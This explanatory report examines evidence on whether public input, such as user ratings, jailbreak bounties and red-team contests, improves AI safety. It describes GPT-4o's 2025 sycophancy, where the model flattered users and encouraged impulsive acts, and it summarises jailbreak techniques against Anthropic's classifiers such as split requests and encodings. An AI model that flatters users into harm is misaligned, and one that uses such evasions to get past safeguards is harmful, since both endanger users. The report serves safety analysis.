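Results also varied with whose ratings the researchers used. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings raised emotional awareness by 0.049 compared with conservatives' ratings, and White participants' ratings raised it by 0.046 compared with Black participants'. GPT-4o-mini again scored the models, so a lower score may only mean that a group understands emotional awareness differently from how GPT-4o-mini scores it. The choice of training method also had a much larger effect than the choice of raters. When the researchers used the same ratings to train models on toxicity and emotional awareness together, direct preference optimization reduced toxicity by 0.159, while another common method reduced it by only 0.020.

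These results provide little evidence about catastrophic failures. A polite answer that recommends ten times the safe dose would score close to zero for toxicity. The averages also hide rare events, since one terrible answer in 1,000 can raise the average by at most 0.001. All seven models were uncensored versions, so they had room for easy improvements that developers of commercial models have usually made already. The researchers compared the trained models only with untrained ones, so the experiment can't show whether ratings from a few experts, or from another AI model, would have worked as well.

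### When users' approval made a model worse

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it much more flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI links such behaviour to mental health risks and the danger of emotional reliance on the model.

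The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI combines several reward signals in training, and the result depends on their relative weights. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

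An example with invented scores shows how this can happen. A user says he feels wonderful and will stop taking his prescribed medicine. One possible answer is to warn him to see his doctor first, and the other is to congratulate him.

| | Main signal | User signal | Total, weighted 80/20 | Total, weighted 60/40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Congratulations | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

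Training favours the warning over the congratulations when the user signal has a weight of 20%. At 40% it favours the congratulations, even though the answers and people's opinions of them are the same. The switch comes at 37.5%, so a developer who sets the weight slightly above that could get quite different behaviour.

OpenAI also decided to release the update because of users' approval. A small number of users had tried it and seemed to like it, and OpenAI's standard tests looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery. It released the update anyway, and later called this "the wrong call". The user trial was very unlikely to catch the problem, because its measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that had helped cause it.

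After the release, OpenAI monitored usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday 27 April it could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version the next day. User feedback contributed to both the fault and its discovery. A written complaint that ChatGPT had praised someone for stopping their medicine would have given OpenAI far more information than a thumbs-down.

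OpenAI promised to test for flattery before each release and to let problems such as deception or unreliability block a launch even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before general release. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the flattery on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That may help, but it could still reward flattery that keeps users satisfied for years.

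OpenAI's account of this update is unusually direct evidence that people's approval of a model can conflict with safety. However, the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI thinks each change may have contributed, so the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone is unknown. OpenAI also described how the model behaved in real use but did not count how many people, if any, were harmed.

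### Anthropic's public challenge and the later redesign

Public contributions are more likely to be traceable to a repair when people are asked to find faults. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to get past a new safeguard for Claude. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the safeguard as separate AI filters that check what a user asks and what the model answers. Anthropic had trained the filters on examples of permitted and forbidden content, which an AI wrote using a list of rules. In a test of 10,000 machine-generated attacks, the filters had cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

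Over seven days, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours and more than 300,000 exchanges with the model trying to find a universal jailbreak that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got all eight answered in the first five days. Four participants then did, one with a jailbreak that Anthropic accepted as universal, and the four shared $55,000. In an earlier two-month bounty, 183 people spent over 3,000 hours on a stricter prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, but that prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

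Anthropic said it would use the findings in later versions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) described the redesign and reported that the earlier filters had trouble with requests split into harmless-looking pieces and with disguised answers. The main remedy was to judge each answer together with the request that produced it. In the final version, a low-compute check of the model's internal activity screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger filter.

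Paid outside testers attacked each version. An attack counted as serious if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions.

| Version | Attempts | Serious finds | Finds per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| Request and answer judged together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| Two-stage filter | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

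The final rate is about a quarter of the original one, but it depends on a single find. At the old rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 serious finds on average. The chance of getting one or none is then

e^(−3.7) × (1 + 3.7) ≈ 12%

so luck could plausibly explain the last row by itself. All three newer versions together had 8 finds in 993,000 attempts, which is less than half the old rate and harder to put down to luck.

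Each filter protected one of three Claude models. Anthropic also built the later filters from newer models and changed the questions and rewards partway through. Cunningham and colleagues don't think the change of protected model matters much in the first comparison, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the filters. But better filter models and different incentives could still explain some of the drop.

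The safeguard improved without refusing more harmless requests. Anthropic says these refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but that comparison uses the original 2025 figure. Compared with the earlier filters in the table, which refused 0.073% of real requests, the drop was about a third.

Outside testers clearly supplied evidence about which versions were weak, but the redesign's link to the public challenge in February is less certain. The challenge's winners had used encodings and harmless-sounding substitutes for dangerous words, and the redesign addressed attacks of the same general kind. However, Anthropic credits "additional adversarial testing" with revealing the weaknesses and does not say that the challenge led to the redesign.

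Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage filter, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme did. The experts needed substantial effort and automated tools, so the two efforts aren't directly comparable. Still, a developer who relied on the bounty alone would have thought the filter stronger than it was.

### Improvements that needed no crowd

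Developers that receive data from a public contest could publish the clearest evidence by showing how often the same attacks worked before and after a repair. The organisers of Gray Swan's 2026 contest, Dziemian and colleagues, have made this easier by turning successful attacks from it into a reusable test. They included up to nine attacks for each combination of model and harmful behaviour so that the easiest targets would not dominate. They kept most of the attacks private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them, and offered to run the full test for others on request.

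The attacks worked far less often on Gemini 3 Pro than on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but this doesn't prove that the contest helped, because the two models differ in far more than any use of contest data. To measure the contest's effect, a developer could train two copies of one model, add the contest attacks to the training of only one, and invite new people to attack both. New attackers are necessary because a model can learn to resist old attacks without becoming much safer against new ones.

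Developers can also produce attacks without a crowd. OpenAI trained an AI attacker called GPT-Red, which could break nearly every model it attacked, up to GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which became highly resistant to them. A model can therefore improve a great deal without a public contest, though resistance is easiest to achieve against the attacker used in training.

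More spending is also a strong alternative explanation for better defences. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the nonprofit FAR.AI, attributes them to effort and investment and finds little sign that greater intelligence alone has made models harder to break. The speaker says his team has still broken every model it tried to test.

In 2022, Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic published 38,961 attacks by crowd workers on language models of several sizes. Larger models were harder to attack if they had been trained with human preference data, but the other kinds of model showed no such trend. The attackers judged their own success, and the models are now obsolete, but the results still suggest that size alone did not make models safer and that people's ratings helped.

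### Bug bounties in ordinary software

Bug bounties have a longer record in ordinary software than in AI. In 2013, Matthew Finifter, Devdatta Akhawe and David Wagner studied the bounty programmes for the Chrome and Firefox web browsers. Each programme cost a little under $600,000 over about three years. Chrome paid 501 bounties, averaging about $1,200, and Firefox paid 190, averaging about $3,000. Outsiders reported about a quarter of the vulnerabilities that the developers fixed in released versions, and the researchers concluded that both programmes compared well on cost with hiring full-time security staff.

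That evidence is observational, since nobody assigned some browsers a bounty and denied it to others. Both developers also had skilled staff who could check reports and write repairs. The bounty payments don't account for much of that work, which became a serious burden for curl. The number of repairs also doesn't measure how much harm was avoided, because repairing a vulnerability protects somebody only if an attacker would otherwise have found and used it before anyone else fixed it.

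The evidence applies best to the ordinary software around an AI model. If wrongly set permissions let an AI agent read hospital records it has no right to see, an engineer can correct the permissions and test the correction. The evidence applies less well to the model's own behaviour, where an attacker may get round a repair by rewording the request. AI companies have one advantage over browser makers, because they can update a model on their own servers for everyone at once.

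### What it would take to measure harm

None of the AI projects above counted injuries or other losses before and after the public contributed, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The lack of counts is not evidence that the contributions failed, since repairing a fault may well have prevented harm that nobody recorded.

Part of the difficulty is arithmetic. Suppose wrong doses reach patients in 1 of every 10,000 recommendations by the hospital's assistant, and a nurse's report leads to a repair that halves the rate. The hospital could randomly give some wards the repaired version first and compare them with the rest. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need about

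7.85 × (0.0001 + 0.00005) ÷ (0.0001 − 0.00005)² ≈ 471,000 recommendations

and more if errors cluster on particular wards. A large hospital group might manage that within a year. Because every ward would use the same underlying model, the comparison would also separate the effect of the repair from that of a better model.

No such trial is possible for the worst failures. A developer can't wait for two groups of water networks to fail at different rates, or withhold a known repair from half of them for comparison.
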